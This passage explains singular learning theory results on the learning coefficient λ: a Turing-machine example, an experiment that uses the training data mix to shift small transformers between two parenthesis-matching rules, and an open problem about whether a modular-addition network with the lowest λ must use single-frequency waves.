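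Murfet and Troiani's simplest full example is a program that decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It starts in the state "reject". When it reads a B in that state, it moves right, and when it reads an A, it switches to "accept" and stays there. With three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, the table has six rows. Each row can be wrong in five ways (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong directions), which gives 30 parameters, so *d*/2 is 15. They run the program for two steps on the six strings of length one or two.

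Of the 30 possible errors, 24 never change an answer on their own. For example, the program never reads a blank while in the accept state, so that row's contents do not matter. What the program writes after finding an A does not matter either, because it never leaves the accept state. The other six errors, such as moving the wrong way after a B, change some answers. Three of the six affect only the string BA, so their effects overlap, and *H* curves in only four of the 30 directions.

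These counts also put bounds on λ. For the excess loss to stay below ε, the probability of a wrong answer has to stay below about √ε. Probabilities cannot be negative, so harmful errors cannot cancel out, and each of the six harmful errors must have a probability of at most about √ε. It is enough for the other 24 to stay below about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, since it takes at least two of them together to do any harm. The volume of good settings is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon^{3}$ and at least of order

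$$\varepsilon^{6/2 + 24/4} = \varepsilon^{9}.$$

So λ lies between 3 and 9, well below 15.

Murfet and Troiani have a general result for the harmless part. If a program still gives the right answers after any combination of up to *C* errors in a set of *k* parameters, then λ for those parameters alone is at most

$$\frac{k}{2(C+1)}.$$

In the example, *k* = 24 and *C* = 1, which gives 6.

This result weakens the argument that a compact program has a low λ, because it links a low λ to tolerance of errors rather than to shortness. A program with redundant instructions that correct its own mistakes could have a lower λ than a shorter program that fails after a single mistake. But the extra instructions can also go wrong, and Murfet and Troiani's bound covers only the protected entries, so adding error correction need not lower λ for the whole program.

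They also compare the program with a second one, found by an automated search, that does the same job with different instructions and moves left after it finds an A. They allow each program one error, remaining in the reject state after reading an A. In both programs this error spoils only the string BA, and in only one way, so λ along that direction is 1/2 for both. The comparison covers just one of the 30 directions, so it does not show which program the posterior would prefer. The linear network with four hidden units is a clearer example of one function with two values of λ, because its exact solutions for one matrix did not all have the same value.

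Murfet and Troiani conclude that the posterior can distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function, but this does not mean that it prefers the more general one. Their programs only have to be right on a fixed, finite set of inputs. In the example, a program that ignored everything after the second symbol would also be a perfect solution, though it would fail on the string BBA. λ also depends on the universal machine, how noise enters and the number of steps, just as a network's λ depends on its architecture.

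### Two rules for parentheses

*Patterning* (January 2026) tested the equal-loss case in trained networks. Small transformers had to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses was correctly nested. The Nested rule accepts a string only if every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one, while the Equal-Count rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Both rules fit the training data, which excludes all strings on which they disagree, such as `))((`.

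The omitted strings then show which rule a network has learned. A network that uses Nested rejects them and scores near 1, while one that uses Equal-Count accepts them and scores near 0. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had already found that trained networks cluster around these two rules, in proportions that depended on the architecture, regularisation and random starting weights.

*Patterning* aimed to control which rule a network learns without showing it any string on which the rules disagree. Because λ depends on the training distribution, a different mix of strings could raise λ for one rule and leave it unchanged for the other. The researchers took the three networks that scored highest on the omitted strings and the three that scored lowest. For each of 1,024 training strings, they estimated how λ around each network would change if that string had more weight. To do this, they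 used SGLD to measure how the string's loss varies together with the overall loss.

Two kinds of string stood out. The calculation predicted that "almost nested" strings would raise λ for Nested and that "almost equal" strings would raise λ for Equal-Count. Almost nested strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `()()))`. Almost equal strings, such as `)))(()`, have counts of opening and closing parentheses that differ by two. Reading from left to right, closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for at least as much of the string as opening ones outnumber closing ones. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding them leaves the two rules with equal loss.

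The original training set had 200,000 strings, half of them correct. For the first new data set, the researchers replaced 36,600 of the incorrect strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For the second, they removed 67,100 incorrect strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. They trained 100 new networks on each of the three data sets. They also estimated λ for 15 of the earlier networks but reported the estimates only in a plot.

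| Training data | Estimated λ for Nested | Estimated λ for Equal-Count | Mean score on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| Almost nested strings added | rose substantially | hardly changed | 0.004 |
| Almost equal strings added | fell the most | fell less | 0.497 |

After the first change, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as planned. If each network follows one rule exactly, a mean score of 0.310 on the original data means that about 31 in 100 had learned Nested, and the second change raised that to about 50. This increase was intended, but the mechanism was not the predicted one, since λ fell for both rules instead of rising for Equal-Count.

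*Patterning* suggests that the second prediction failed because the calculation assumes tiny changes to the data, and these changes were large. Another reason may be that the calculation estimates how the average of the original loss would change if the sampler used the new data, whereas λ on the new data uses the new data for both the sampler and the loss. For example, suppose the loss is quadratic in one parameter, and a string whose loss curves more steeply than average gets more weight. The average of the original loss then falls, but λ stays at exactly 1/2.

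The experiment supports the idea that the data can shift the choice between rules through λ, but it has gaps. Nearly a fifth of the first new data set consisted of a kind of string that is rare among random ones, which could affect which rule gradient descent learns first, regardless of the effect on λ. A control data set with as many unusual strings but no predicted effect on the gap in λ would help separate the two explanations. The text also describes how each rule's estimate changed, but not which rule had the lower estimate on the original data. At the sampler's settings (*n*β = 100 and a tether of 500), a direction adds more than half of its full contribution only if its curvature exceeds 5, so the estimates mostly reflect steep directions.

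The proportions do not look like posterior odds either. With 200,000 examples and equal losses, a gap of 1 in λ gives odds of 200,000 to 1, ignoring constants. The gap would have to be about 0.07 to explain a split of about two to one between the rules. The results better fit the weaker claim that lowering a solution's λ makes gradient descent somewhat more likely to find it.

The experiment also shows that λ can be a poor guide to the intended rule, since a designer who wanted Nested could not have inferred from a low λ that a network had learned it. Both rules gave the same answers on all the added strings, so those strings carried no information about whether `))((` counts as correct. Yet one set pushed every network towards Equal-Count, and the other pushed some towards Nested.

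### Does the simplest exact fit use waves?

Levine poses a mathematical problem about whether a low λ forces a particular mechanism. The problem uses the quadratic network that Cullen and colleagues trained to add *a* and *b* modulo *p*, where *p* is odd. Each hidden neuron's incoming weights act as two lookup tables, one for *a* and one for *b*, and the neuron squares the sum of the two entries. The network has at least 2*p* − 1 hidden neurons, and the loss is the squared error averaged over all *p*² pairs (*a*, *b*).

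Some exact solutions to this task are easy to read. In them, every neuron that contributes to the output uses a single frequency, so each of its two lookup tables is a constant plus a wave of the form

$$\alpha\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p}\right) + \beta\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p}\right).$$

Up to a change of basis, this is the circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in trained networks. Levine fixes a ball in parameter space that contains one of these solutions. The problem is to prove or refute that every exact solution with the smallest local λ in the ball has the same single-frequency form, apart from neurons that contribute nothing.

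The smallest case, *p* = 3, is trivial because any table of three numbers is a constant plus a wave of one frequency, so every exact solution has the required form. With *p* = 5 there are two frequencies, and a neuron can mix them. Levine therefore suggests starting with *p* = 5 and nine hidden neurons. That network has 135 parameters and has to match 125 output values. He proposes using its symmetries to classify the solutions with the smallest λ, or using computer algebra to find a counterexample.

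A proof would mean that, in this network, geometric simplicity leads to a mechanism that a person can read from the weights. This would partly answer Skalse's objection, for one task and one architecture. A counterexample would be an exact solution whose λ is as low as any in the ball but whose neurons mix frequencies. Researchers could not then assume that they can understand a network with the lowest possible λ.

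Neither result would show whether the general solution has a lower λ than a memorising one, and the grokking measurements did not settle this either. The loss in Levine's problem covers the whole table, so every exact solution gives the right answer for every pair, whether or not anyone can interpret its weights.
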